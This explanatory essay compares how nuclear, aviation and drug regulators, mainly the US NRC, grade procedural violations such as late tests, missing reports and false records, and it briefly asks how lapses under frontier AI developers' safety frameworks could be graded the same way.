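# How nuclear, aviation and drug regulators grade procedural violations, and which tests could grade lapses under AI safety frameworks

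## What it means to grade a violation

Safety regulators find far more violations than they punish. They grade each violation by how much it matters, and use the grade to decide whether to issue a fine, send a letter or only require a correction. Grading is easy when a reactor leaks or an aircraft loses a part in flight, but much harder when a company didn't follow a required procedure and nothing went wrong.

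In each of the following examples, a required test takes place three days late. At a nuclear power plant, operators must start the emergency diesel generator at fixed intervals to show that it would supply power if the grid failed. They start it three days after the last date the plant's license allows, and it runs perfectly. In an aircraft maintenance shop, a technician sends a torque wrench for its calibration check three days late, and the laboratory finds it accurate. In a drug plant, a chemist tests stored tablets for strength three days after the date in the plant's written testing program, and the tablets pass.

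These three lapses may not be equally serious, even though the delay was the same, the results were all good and nobody was hurt. For three days the reactor depended on a generator that nobody had checked on time. Mechanics may have used the wrench on engines that have flown since. Patients were taking tablets from the same batch, which they had no way to check. It might also matter whether somebody forgot the date or put the test off for fear of the result. Regulators disagree on which of these differences should count.

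### Procedural and substantive violations

A procedural violation is a failure to do, record, report or get approval for something in the required way, whether or not any harm or unsafe condition followed. Testing a generator late is a procedural violation even if the generator starts. A substantive violation is a failure to keep the plant, aircraft or product in the safe condition that the rules require, such as having a generator that will not start. Some procedural violations are too serious to dismiss as paperwork.

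Suppose a maker of injectable drugs installs a new sterilizer without validating it, so no documented trials show that the cycle kills microbes everywhere in a full load. Every batch then passes its sterility test. The missing validation looks procedural, but the trials would have been the main reason to believe that the vials were sterile. The sterility test is weaker evidence because it uses up the vials it examines, so the laboratory can open only a few. If one vial in a hundred is contaminated and the laboratory opens 20 at random, the chance that it finds nothing is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. A long run of passes would rule out a problem that large, but not a smaller one. With one bad vial in 10,000, fifty batches in a row would pass about 90 percent of the time. Without the trials, nobody can show that the vials are unsafe or fully establish that they are safe.

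Suppose a reactor operator finds a cracked valve, fails to report it as the rules require, and replaces it two months later. Only the missing report remains to be corrected, but for those two months the plant had a defect and the regulator had no chance to order a shutdown or ask whether other plants had the same valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes such failures seriously even when they are accidental. Its Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025) explains that both the NRC and the companies monitor safety largely through complete, accurate and timely records and reports, but cautions that such a violation is not automatically significant to safety. So calling a lapse procedural does not determine its grade.

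### Breach, severity, fault and sanction

People arguing about a violation often fail to separate four questions: whether somebody broke a rule, how serious the breach was, how blameworthy the violator was, and what sanction should follow.

The late generator test shows how breach, severity, fault and sanction differ. Whether there was a breach depends on the test date and the license. Severity depends on what the delay did or could have done. Fault concerns the people responsible. A planner who misread a schedule and a manager who postponed the test because he suspected the generator would fail have committed the same breach, with the same lucky result, but hardly anyone would blame them equally. The sanction may then depend on facts that have little to do with the other three, such as whether the company reported the breach voluntarily.

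The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the four fairly separate. Under Order 2150.3C, the FAA (2022) manual for its enforcement staff, investigators first ask whether the evidence proves a violation. If it does not, they close the case and can at most recommend good practice. If it does, they choose between working with the violator to fix the problem, an administrative action such as a warning letter, and legal enforcement. Where legal enforcement is meant to punish or deter, staff determine the severity level, then culpability, and then look up the range of sanctions in a matrix. The FAA treats fines and fixed-term suspensions as punitive, but revocations and indefinite suspensions as remedial.

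The NRC also works in steps, identifying a violation, assessing it and then deciding how to dispose of it, but it includes fault in the assessment. It weighs four factors: actual consequences, potential consequences, any effect on its own ability to oversee, and willfulness, which covers both deliberate violations and careless disregard for the requirement. The NRC listed no change to this scheme when it announced a revised policy in February 2026 (NRC, 2026). An NRC severity level is therefore partly a judgment of the violator, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether it reflects danger, fault or both.

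There is a decent argument for combining safety significance and the company's conduct in one grade. The NRC relies on companies to be candid, so a dishonest company is arguably a safety problem in itself. An NRC commissioner, voting for changes to the policy, called risk and safety significance the primary factors but not the only ones, and contrasted a willful violation with one that a company discovers in good faith. However, a combined grade gives less information about the lapse itself.

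In practice the four often don't occur together. The NRC calls its least significant violations "minor"; a company must correct them, but the NRC normally takes no enforcement action and does not mention them in inspection reports. The FAA has a program under which pilots and others can report unsafe conditions to NASA. If a person with a clean record over the previous five years reports in time, and the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the FAA may still issue an order that finds the violation and names the sanction, but then waive the sanction. Danger can also exist without a breach. When new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC can demand more than its existing rules require. It can also let a reactor keep running in breach of a rule if the breach adds no undue risk.

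### Who the regulators are

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian uses of nuclear material in the United States, including commercial and research reactors, nuclear medicine, fuel plants, transport, waste and the dismantling of old facilities. It can also act against contractors, suppliers and individual employees. Its main tools are the notice of violation, which normally requires the recipient to explain in writing what went wrong and how it will fix it, and the fine (civil penalty). It can also order a company to stop work, revoke a license or ban a person from the industry, and it refers suspected crimes to the Department of Justice. It uses the heavier tools sparingly. In *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reported 71 escalated actions, roughly those for the more serious violations, in 2025 and 73 in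 2024. For most violations at power reactors, the NRC ranks the risk by color, from green up to red, instead of assigning a severity level.

The FAA regulates civil aviation in the United States, including airlines, pilots, mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers and airports. It also regulates people who ship dangerous goods by air and companies that launch rockets. The FAA can reinspect any civil aircraft and reexamine any pilot at any time, subpoena witnesses and records, impose fines, and suspend or revoke the certificates required to fly or repair an aircraft. An inspector who finds an airliner unfit to fly can ground it for five days by notifying the airline.

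The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a narrower job because it shares the work with national authorities. According to EASA's *What does the Agency do?*, the agency drafts safety rules and inspects how member states apply them, while national authorities license pilots and certify individual aircraft. EASA certifies the designs of aircraft, engines and parts. Under EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Continuing Airworthiness* (2021), national authorities oversee repair shops based in the EU, and EASA oversees those based outside it. *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), since repealed, let the European Commission, at EASA's request, fine a company that held an EASA certificate up to 4 percent of its annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. The regulation that replaced it, which Gibraltar Laws (2018) reproduces, also has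 an article on fines.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug plants in the United States, and foreign plants that supply the American market, for compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP). GMP is the set of methods, controls and records that the law requires for making medicines. Inspectors leave a written list of objectionable conditions, and the agency may then send a public warning letter, withhold approval of new products from the plant, or stop its shipments at the border. The FDA normally goes to court through the Department of Justice to seize a drug or shut down a production line against the owner's will. It has no general power to fine a drug maker for poor manufacturing practice. It doesn't need to prove that a medicine is defective, because US law treats a drug as adulterated if the maker breached GMP in producing it.

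### Why regulators grade at all

The NRC accepts that some requirements matter more to safety than others, so it would be strange for it to respond to all breaches alike. Yet some of its language leans toward treating every rule as equally binding and every breach as equally bad. It presumes that the public is adequately protected when companies comply with its requirements, which makes any breach look like a gap in that protection. An earlier version of its policy also demanded "meticulous attention to detail" (NRC, 1995).

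The most practical reason is that inspectors are few and have limited time, and documenting trivial lapses leaves them less of it to look for dangerous ones. In 1995 the NRC abolished the lowest of its five severity levels so that inspection and enforcement would concentrate on safety. It went further in the same direction in March 2026, when it announced leaner reactor inspections, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would let the agency and the industry "focus on what matters most today" (NRC, 2026). But if inspectors do not normally write up minor violations, outsiders will struggle to see when a plant is accumulating them.

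Grading also keeps penalties in proportion, which is partly a matter of fairness between companies. A team that reviewed the NRC's enforcement program in 1994 and 1995 broadly approved of it but wanted a simpler way of setting fines, to make outcomes more predictable and the agency's regional offices more consistent with one another. A 2008 EU regulation required fines to reflect the gravity of the case and the company's means, with particular attention to how far the breach had compromised safety. In Britain, which kept a version of the EU's rules for repair shops, grading is a legal duty. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* (2023), the agency must have a system for analyzing its findings for their safety significance.

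Grades also show the public and companies how serious a regulator considers a violation. People who live near a reactor learn very little from reading that inspectors found a dozen violations there unless they also know how bad the violations were. A muddled scale can mislead companies too. The same review team found that the NRC had at times sent companies mixed messages, and it urged the agency to put more weight on finding problems before they cause an event and on correcting them promptly. Grades can also encourage companies to look for their own lapses. A company that expects a heavy penalty for every lapse has a good reason not to look, and a regulator that is visibly lenient about small, honest mistakes weakens that reason.

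### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written similar rules for themselves. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, what safeguards each level of capability requires, and who decides. A developer might promise, for instance, to check at fixed intervals whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to tighten security if it could. Much of a framework is procedure, such as running a test by a set date, writing up the result, and getting a particular person's approval before release. Developers can therefore commit procedural violations, which need grading too. If a developer runs the weapons test three days late and finds nothing alarming, the company can call the lapse trivial because the model passed, and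 a critic can answer that people were using the model for three days before anyone knew it would pass. The same disagreement could arise over the diesel generator, but there the company did not write the rule, and an outside inspector decides how much the delay mattered.

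## Added risk: how the US nuclear regulator ranks reactor lapses

The NRC grades most lapses at power reactors by added risk, meaning how much more likely the lapse made a serious accident. It has done so since 2000, when it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and rating operating reactors. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), in which the agency's staff proposed a large overhaul.

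The Reactor Oversight Process divides safety into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. They are the events that could start an accident, the systems that would respond to one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, emergency planning, radiation doses to workers, radiation doses to the public, and security. The test for a lapse depends on the cornerstone it affects, so inspectors grade a broken cooling pump differently from a broken security fence.

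### From a concern to a finding

Grading starts when an inspector identifies what the NRC calls an issue of concern, a well-defined observation that might bear on safety or security. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), the inspector first checks whether the issue is a violation that was willful, contributed to actual harm, or impairs the NRC's oversight, such as a missing report. These violations normally receive a severity level instead of a color.

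For everything else, the inspector asks whether the issue resulted from the company's failure to meet a requirement or standard, and whether the company should have prevented it because it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If both answers are yes, the company has a performance deficiency.

A planner who misreads the schedule and tests the emergency generator three days late has clearly caused a performance deficiency. If the generator instead fails because of a flaw inside a sealed part, which no reasonable check would have found, there is no performance deficiency, and the NRC gives the failure no color, however dangerous it was. Considering foreseeability therefore adds a small element of fault to a system that otherwise measures risk. A company is held only to what a reasonable operator would have prevented, so it can fall short without anyone having been reckless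 or dishonest.

The NRC distinguishes a performance deficiency, which is the company's lapse, from the damage that follows. *Significance Determination Process* (2026), its manual chapter on assigning colors, gives the example of a safety pump that does not work. The broken pump is a degraded condition, and the deficiency is whatever the company did wrong to cause it, such as failing to write an adequate maintenance procedure. Inspectors grade the risk from the broken pump and assign that grade to the deficiency. A procedural lapse's grade therefore depends almost entirely on what it did to the plant.

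A company can receive a formal finding for breaching a standard that no law required it to meet. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines a self-imposed standard as an expectation that the company set for itself and that is not a regulatory requirement. Voluntary industry initiatives also count. The company must have intended to meet the standard, but inspectors may infer that intention if the company wrote the standard into its own procedures, or if the industry committed to it through its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. Such a breach is not a violation, because that term covers only legally binding requirements, but the finding still gets a color and counts in the NRC's assessment of the plant.

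This could discourage companies from setting themselves strict standards. The NRC has softened the effect by treating many breaches of unusually strict standards as minor. The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), a collection of worked examples that inspectors used until 2026, includes a case about foam that seals holes in walls against fire and flood. A plant's repair procedure required half an inch of foam to protrude from each repaired seal, and an inspector measured three-eighths. The foam's manufacturer accepted a quarter of an inch. The plant had broken its own rule, so the shortfall was a performance deficiency, but a minor one because the seal still worked.

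A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. A minor one gets no color, and inspectors do not normally write it up.

### From green to red

A finding's color indicates how much risk the lapse added, from green (very low) through white (low) and yellow (moderate) to red (high). Where analysts can put a number on the risk, they use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people to estimate how often accidents would happen. Two of its outputs matter here. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is the expected number per year in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. The analyst estimates each figure for the plant in its degraded state, subtracts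 the normal figure, and compares the difference with these thresholds from the NRC manual:

| Color | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in 10,000,000, up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
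| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

Each of the middle bands spans a factor of ten, which suits such rough estimates. An analyst whose figure is off by a factor of two will often still reach the right color, unless the true value is close to a boundary.

Suppose that mechanics skip a step while servicing an emergency cooling pump, and that the pump can no longer start. As long as it stays broken, core damage frequency is higher by 2 in 100,000 a year. If the pump stayed broken for a whole year, the finding would be yellow. But the NRC counts only the exposure time, the period during which the equipment could not do its job, including the time spent repairing it. If the pump is out for 30 days, the added risk is

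2/100,000 × 30/365 ≈ 1.6 in a million,

and the finding is white. If it is out for only three days, the added risk is about 0.16 in a million, and the finding is green. The boundary falls at a little over 18 days. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets out the same weighting for risks that arise during maintenance: it multiplies the added frequency by the hours it lasted and divides by the 8,760 hours in a year.

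The mechanics made the same mistake in both cases. The only difference was how long the pump stayed broken before somebody found and repaired it, which could reflect either the plant's diligence or just the date of the next routine test. Counting that time seems right as a measure of danger, because a pump that is broken for ten times as long is ten times as likely to be broken when the plant needs it. But it is a much weaker measure of how well the mechanics follow procedures.

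Inspectors can normally use screening questions to confirm that a finding is green. Any finding they cannot show to be green goes to a panel of NRC managers. The agency aims to assign a final color within 255 days of identifying the issue.

Core damage calculations do not suit some cornerstones, so the NRC uses other measures for them. The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026) uses the legal limit on a worker's dose. For most overexposures, a dose of up to twice the limit is white, up to five times is yellow, and anything higher is red.

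Few findings are worse than green. King counted 972 findings from a ten-year period under the inspection procedure that covers how companies identify and fix their own problems, and twelve were white. The NRC uses the colors to help decide how much extra inspection a plant receives, and in May 2026 it changed its rules for adding up white findings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors in the system were in the top performance category for 2025, and the other five had only one or two items of low significance to resolve. So for the great majority of lapses, the practical question is whether they are green or minor.

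### Where the line lay before 2026

Until 2026, inspectors classed a performance deficiency as more than minor if they answered yes to any of three questions. Could they reasonably view it as a precursor to a significant event? Could it lead to a more significant safety concern if nobody corrected it? Did it harm the objective of one of the cornerstones, such as keeping safety systems available and reliable?

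These questions are hard to apply to paperwork, because almost any lapse could lead to something worse if it went on long enough. The NRC tried to make the answers more consistent by publishing a collection of examples, which describe a lapse and then give facts that would make it minor or more than minor.

In one example, operators testing a safety pump skip a page of the procedure and fail to record a section of the test. The lapse is minor if the company repeats the test and the pump passes, or if the rest of the original test, the previous complete test and the company's reasons for delaying a repeat show that the pump worked. It is more than minor if the repeat test shows that the pump would not have done its job, or if the company cannot justify the delay.

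In another example, a drawing shows a plug valve where the plant has a ball valve. The error is minor if the installed valve is correct and only the drawing is wrong. It is more than minor if engineers have since used the plug valve's characteristics from the drawing in another modification or calculation.

In a third example, a plant must take and analyze a sample of reactor coolant within two hours of a large change in power, but does so 35 minutes late. The lapse is minor if the analysis can account for the delay and the results are within limits. It is more than minor if the delay was long enough to make the results unreliable.

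The skipped page can become more than minor because the pump turns out to be broken. The drawing becomes more than minor once the mistake has spread, and the late sample does once the plant can no longer trust the evidence, even if no equipment fails. The document told inspectors that a deficiency could be more than minor even if the equipment remained operable, meaning able to perform its specified safety function. In another example, a calculation error was more than minor if it raised reasonable doubt about whether equipment would survive an earthquake and forced the company to redo the calculation, even if the equipment later proved sound. The old threshold therefore gave some weight to lost assurance as well as to equipment failure.

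### The 2026 reform

When the NRC announced leaner inspections in March 2026, it also set a much higher threshold for findings. Congress had directed the agency in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to improve its inspection programs, and a May 2025 executive order required it to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators. The staff responded with a plan to cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent and replace the three questions, which King sent to the commissioners on February 6, 2026.

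In the NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, the staff argued that answers to the screening questions depended too much on the inspector. They pointed out that the manual used phrases such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern" without defining them, and that even inspectors with similar training and experience could interpret them differently. Training in 2015 had reduced differences between the agency's regions, but it was given only once, and its effect faded as inspectors left.

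They also argued that green had become so broad that the public could learn little from it. A small arithmetical error that left equipment working and a failure that disabled the same equipment could both be rated green. Many green findings involved problems such as a missing assumption in a calculation or a late evaluation that left the equipment fully capable.

The staff considered keeping the old threshold and abolishing green findings, but chose to limit green findings to lapses with an actual impact. None of these options would have split green into two grades, a change that might have cleared up the mixed message while keeping the smaller lapses in the reports.

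The staff compared the plan with practice at five other federal agencies, including the FAA and the FDA. They concluded that all five seemed to reserve formal enforcement for serious, willful or repeated violations and that most handled the rest informally. The comparison supports leniency about sanctions more strongly than it supports leaving lapses out of reports, because some of the informal tools the staff listed, such as warning letters and observation forms, leave a written record.

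King described what would count as actual impact for each cornerstone. A lapse that might start an accident counts only if it upset the plant, for example by causing an unplanned shutdown. A lapse involving safety systems or barriers counts only if it left something inoperable or unavailable, or removed the grounds for presuming that it would work. A loss of safety margin that does not call operability into question is minor. In emergency planning, a lapse counts only if it affected the plant's ability to respond. In security, it counts only if it affected that ability or significantly compromised control over who can enter. An earlier draft seems to have counted little for safety systems besides equipment that failed to start or keep running. After comments from colleagues, the staff widened it to cover all inoperable equipment.

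The Commission approved the new threshold on March 25, 2026 (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). On April 30, the NRC released 25 revised manual documents, listed in its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026). The new screening took effect on May 18. The old questions and the collection of examples went out of use. The criteria for some cornerstones came later. Those for workers' radiation doses took effect on August 3, and the NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) added those for radioactive effluents and transport on August 7.

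The detailed criteria are slightly less strict about actual impact than the staff paper suggests. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new threshold for safety systems in a running reactor. A lapse is minor if the system stayed operable without any help, and green if it stayed operable only because of repairs, temporary measures, a revised procedure or a fresh analysis. Because needing a fresh analysis is enough to make a lapse green, the criteria keep a little of the old concern with reasonable doubt.

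Even so, some lapses that used to be findings probably no longer are. In one of the old examples, a pump vibrated slightly more than the plant's own limit allowed, so the plant's procedure required a test every nine months instead of every 18. Nobody noticed, and the extra test was never done. Under the old guidance this was more than minor once nine months had passed, because the plant had not done the checks meant to show that a deteriorating pump was still reliable. The same lapse would now normally be minor if the pump turned out to be fine and needed no repair or new analysis. The generator test done three days late would now normally be minor too, provided the generator ran.

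#### Maintenance risk assessments

The new criteria for maintenance risk assessments cover a procedural duty. Before taking equipment out of service, a plant must assess how the work will change its overall risk, and it must then manage any increase. The 2024 version of the NRC's guidance on grading failures to do this applied only to lapses that inspectors had already judged more than minor. The 2026 version also includes criteria for making that judgment.

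A deficiency goes straight to a risk calculation if the plant based a decision on a risk model with an error that understated risk, or if the plant's only failure was not taking precautions it should have. In other cases, the inspector asks whether the true risk was higher than the plant had calculated. If it was, the inspector asks whether a correct assessment would have put the plant in a higher risk category or led it to take more precautions. If the answer to either question is no, the deficiency is minor.

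Suppose the plant in the pump example takes the pump out of service for planned work and forgets to assess the risk. Under common industry guidance, plants can use their normal work controls if the work adds less than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. A three-day job adds about 0.16 in a million, so an assessment would have changed nothing, and the lapse is minor. A 30-day job adds about 1.6 in a million, so an assessment would have led to precautions, such as working around the clock to shorten the job. The plant never estimated any of that increase, so the NRC would base its grade on the full increase, and the finding would be white unless the plant had taken some effective precautions anyway.

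In effect, the inspector asks whether doing the assessment would have changed what anybody did. This is a sensible test when an assessment is meant to inform a decision, but it requires somebody to work out afterwards what the assessment should have found. That is usually possible at a reactor because the plant has a detailed risk model and a record of which equipment was out of service and for how long.

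#### Radiation and luck

The NRC treats a lapse as more than minor if it created a substantial potential for a worker to be overexposed to radiation, even if no overexposure occurred. Under its criteria, "No credit is given for luck." The inspector considers whether a small change in the circumstances would have pushed the dose over the legal limit. For example, the worker could reasonably have stayed longer or stood closer, the source could have been stronger, or somebody could have moved the object that happened to shield it. In the manual's example, a worker in a spent fuel canal picks up a piece of radioactive debris against instructions and receives a dose within the limit. The lapse is more than minor because more highly radioactive pieces lay in the same area and nothing prevented the worker from picking up one of those. Failing to monitor a worker's dose when the rules require it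 is also more than minor.

However, the same revision limited how severely a near miss can be rated. Previously, a substantial potential for overexposure could help raise a finding above green, but now any finding without an actual overexposure is green. The treatment of luck also differs between cornerstones. A plant that skips a pump test and then finds that the pump was fine gets credit for luck, at least if nobody had to repair or reanalyze anything.

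### The worry about early signs

The staff paper came with a formal objection to the new threshold, filed under the NRC's non-concurrence procedure for recording dissent. The NRC did not publish the objection's text, but the sign-off page in King marks Region III, which oversees reactors in the Midwest, as not concurring.

The NRC's published summary describes the risks of a rule that requires actual impact. Such a rule could make it harder to document and track deteriorating equipment, recurring failures, and large losses of margin. If a plant quickly restores equipment without investigating why it degraded, the underlying problem could stay hidden. Small lapses are also evidence about safety culture, the habits and attitudes that make people at a plant take safety seriously. One skipped page in a test record means very little, but a dozen in a year suggest that people have stopped following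 procedures, even if none of the omissions disabled any equipment.

Commissioner Matthew Marzano voted for the threshold but was uneasy about combining it with so many other cuts. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026), he warned that the changes together "may turn a proactive process into a reactive one." He also pointed out that the color grades don't reflect the value of engineering inspections, which mostly produce findings of very low significance because their purpose is to discover how close equipment is to failing before it fails.

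The staff replied, correctly, that companies must still fix every violation, even minor ones. This addresses the concern that plants could ignore small lapses, but it does less to help outsiders notice when those lapses accumulate.

The NRC staff also promised exceptions. If headquarters agrees, inspectors can document a lapse that has no actual impact but is novel, keeps recurring without effective correction, or substantially reduces safety margins or layers of protection. This is a real concession, because these cases most worried the critics. But the staff expected to make exceptions only rarely, and under the NRC's new rules the director of reactor oversight must approve any departure from the screening guidance. The exceptions also bring back some of the judgment the reform was supposed to remove, since someone has to decide what counts as a substantial reduction.

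The staff's third answer was a new list in public inspection reports, titled "Noteworthy Corrective Action Documents Generated as a Result of this Inspection." For an issue below the threshold, inspectors can record the number of the company's corrective action document and a short description, so that later inspectors can check that the company fixed the problem. An entry is not an enforcement action. Marzano wanted the staff to make sure the reports included this information, and the NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) revised the chapter on writing reports to reflect the Commission's decision. But the NRC's screening chapter says only that inspectors "may" list the documents for minor violations. If inspectors do so consistently, the list could preserve much of the trend information that green findings used to provide. Otherwise, readers might not be able to tell whether a plant with a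 short list is well run or its inspector was too busy to list more.

Finally, the staff argued that other parts of the program would still catch early decline: the inspectors stationed permanently at each plant, continued attention to how companies fix their problems, unchanged coverage of every inspection area, and yearly contact with engineering inspectors. The Commission then kept a team inspection of corrective action programs that the staff had wanted to drop from the routine program, but made it smaller and limited it to once every three years. It also cut the new engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which removed one of the staff's reasons for expecting oversight to remain strong.

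The staff plan to review the effects by December 2028, and Herrera recorded that the Commission also wants an assessment of the cumulative effect of this and other regulatory changes. The reviewers will not learn much from a fall in the number of green findings, because the higher threshold would reduce the number even if no plant had changed its behavior.

### Dropping an unclear case

Inspectors sometimes cannot tell whether a company broke a rule. Many reactors are decades old, and their licenses depend on correspondence, analyses and commitments whose meaning may be unclear. Specialists could spend weeks working out whether a 40-year-old letter requires a certain test, even when the answer hardly matters to safety.

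For these cases the NRC has a procedure called Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution, which lets inspectors stop work on an issue without deciding whether there was a breach. Under the NRC's screening directions, they can normally use it only if three conditions hold. First, after considering the company's information and their own, they have been unable to conclude that the company violated a requirement or failed to meet a self-imposed standard. Second, the issue could not be worse than green, or worse than severity level IV. Third, settling the question would not be a good use of the agency's resources, or would probably make it miss its own deadlines. Inspectors can instead refer the question to technical specialists at headquarters, who may recommend dropping it on the same grounds.

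Inspectors are not supposed to use the procedure to avoid an argument when the NRC finds the requirement clear and the company disputes it. The time they spend answering the company's points should not count toward the decision to stop, because otherwise a company could escape a finding by arguing at length.

The 2026 guidance encourages inspectors to drop unclear cases early. After the on-site work ends, managers must review every open issue each week and decide whether to continue. Division managers should consider stopping once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours helping with a question. Inspectors may consider stopping sooner if the NRC budgeted only an hour or two for the inspection.

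When inspectors drop a case, they estimate how serious the lapse would be before establishing whether it broke a rule. If it would be green at worst, they may never find out whether it did. This saves effort, but the company does not learn what the rule requires, and the same question could come up at the next plant with similar paperwork. Where an ambiguity has wider consequences, the NRC can clarify the requirement separately, for example through guidance to the whole industry.

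## Harm to oversight: late reports, false records and missing approvals

The NRC gives false reports, late reports and missing approvals severity levels under an older system that it calls traditional enforcement, instead of ranking them by color. The color ranking depends on the chance of core damage, which most of these lapses do not change. Suppose a company tells the NRC that it has inspected a valve when it has not, and the valve turns out to be sound. The chance of core damage is the same as if the company had told the truth, so the color ranking would put the lie at the bottom. The NRC grades these lapses separately because it learns much of what it knows about a plant from the company that runs it.

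Under the current rules, which took effect on February 27, 2026, a lapse that impairs the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ability to oversee is a regulatory process violation. Wright voted for the rules as the agency's chairman in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* and attached the full text with his edits. These violations include giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate information, failing to make a required report, changing operations without a required approval, and letting the plant's official safety analysis go out of date. Reactor operators may make many changes without asking, but only after analyzing whether the change needs approval. Skipping that analysis is a violation even if no approval was necessary.

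The NRC also assigns severity levels to reactor violations that were willful, caused actual harm, or have no link to a finding under the Reactor Oversight Process. At hospitals, fuel plants and other sites outside that process, it assigns severity levels to all violations.

One event can receive both kinds of grade. If a mechanic willfully botches a repair and the pump cannot run, the NRC can give the willful lapse a severity level and the pump failure a color. Staff may consider the color when choosing the severity level, but should not let the severity level or a fine influence the color, which keeps the colors closer to a pure measure of risk.

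### The severity levels

Level I is for violations that caused, or could have caused, serious harm to safety or security, for example because a safety system failed when it was needed in an emergency. Level II is for significant consequences, for example when a system was unable for an extended period to cope with a serious event. Level III is for moderate consequences, for example when the system was out of action for a relatively short time. Level IV violations had little or no potential to cause harm but are of more than minor concern. Violations below level IV are classed as minor. The levels are not strictly comparable between activities, so a level II violation in shipping radioactive material need not be as dangerous as one at a reactor.

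The NRC chooses a violation's severity level by considering its actual consequences, its potential consequences, its effect on the NRC's oversight and whether it was willful. Actual consequences include radiation doses above the legal limit, core damage and the loss of an important safety barrier. Potential consequences are those that a credible accident could have produced.

The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* states that in a near miss, where a company stayed within a limit only through luck, the staff ask whether it had adequate controls rather than whether it crossed the limit. Inspectors use much the same reasoning when they screen radiation doses to workers.

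Harm to oversight is harder to measure because nothing physical has happened. The NRC mainly deals with this by asking what it would have done if it had received the right information on time.

### Grading a regulatory process violation

The NRC normally bases the severity of a failure to report on the matter that the company should have reported. In transport, for example, failing to notify the NRC of a level I or II violation is itself level II, and failing to notify it of a level III violation is level III. The NRC may treat a late report as less severe than no report, depending on the circumstances.

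The NRC normally cites a company for failing to report a problem only if the company knew about it. Not realizing that the problem had to be reported is not normally an excuse. If it were, companies would have less reason to learn the reporting rules.

For any process violation, NRC staff may consider how serious the underlying problem was and whether the lapse impeded or influenced an NRC action. They may also consider how senior the people involved were, why they failed given their position and training, and whether the lapse invalidates the basis for the plant's license. A false figure from a vice president who prepared for months can therefore be graded as more serious than the same figure from a new clerk.

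The policy's examples of inaccurate information and missing reports follow a fairly regular pattern:

| What the NRC would probably have done if it had known | Not willful | Willful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the company to stop work, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsidered its position, or made substantial further inquiries | Level III | Level II |
| Widened its next routine inspection | Level IV | Typically at least level III |

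The bottom-right entry comes from the general definition of level III, and the others come from specific examples. For false information, the higher grades in the right-hand column apply when a company official was responsible.

Some more concrete examples cover errors in performance indicators, the color-coded statistics that reactor operators send the NRC on matters such as unplanned shutdowns. An error is level IV if accurate data would have turned the indicator from green to white, and level III if accurate data would have turned it from green to yellow or red.

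A company licensed by a state that regulates its own nuclear materials must file a form before it works where the NRC has jurisdiction. Failing to file is normally a level III violation. It drops to level IV if it is the company's first such lapse, the work is brief and of low priority for inspection, and the NRC would not have visited anyway. In that case, the NRC did not miss an inspection because of the unfiled form, so the lapse did little harm to oversight.

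Some examples do not depend on what the NRC would have done. Deliberately failing to report a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard is level I without further conditions. Missing approvals can have serious consequences even when the work is sound. The NRC has grounds to refuse a license to a company that starts building a uranium enrichment plant before the agency finishes its environmental review. Letting someone into a reactor's secure areas unescorted before completing the required checks is level III, and the example does not require the person to turn out to be a threat.

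#### Guessing what the regulator would have done

The 2026 revision added how the NRC would have responded without the violation to the general definitions of levels III and IV. If a company official impeded or influenced a specific regulatory action, such as a licensing decision, the violation is typically at least level III if the NRC would likely have decided differently without that interference, and level IV if it would not.

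Industry commenters called this vague. One argued that serious enforcement should rest on "easily discernible, objective criteria" and that the word "likely" could lead to arbitrary conclusions. The commenter suggested a probability analysis for technical matters and the legal standard of "more probable than not" for the rest. The NRC staff made no change, replying that the policy's examples already used the word "likely," that no two cases are the same, and that a rigid criterion would keep them from considering each case's facts. They added that the new wording gives less weight to cases in which the NRC would have asked more questions but reached the same decision.

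The commenters had a point. A risk model can estimate how a broken pump affected core damage frequency, and the company can check the arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable model of what officials would have decided. The NRC both assigns the grade and supplies the main evidence for it, and after a serious event its staff have strong reasons to believe they would have acted. Replacing "likely" with "more probable than not" would not have helped much, because the problem is the evidence rather than the threshold.

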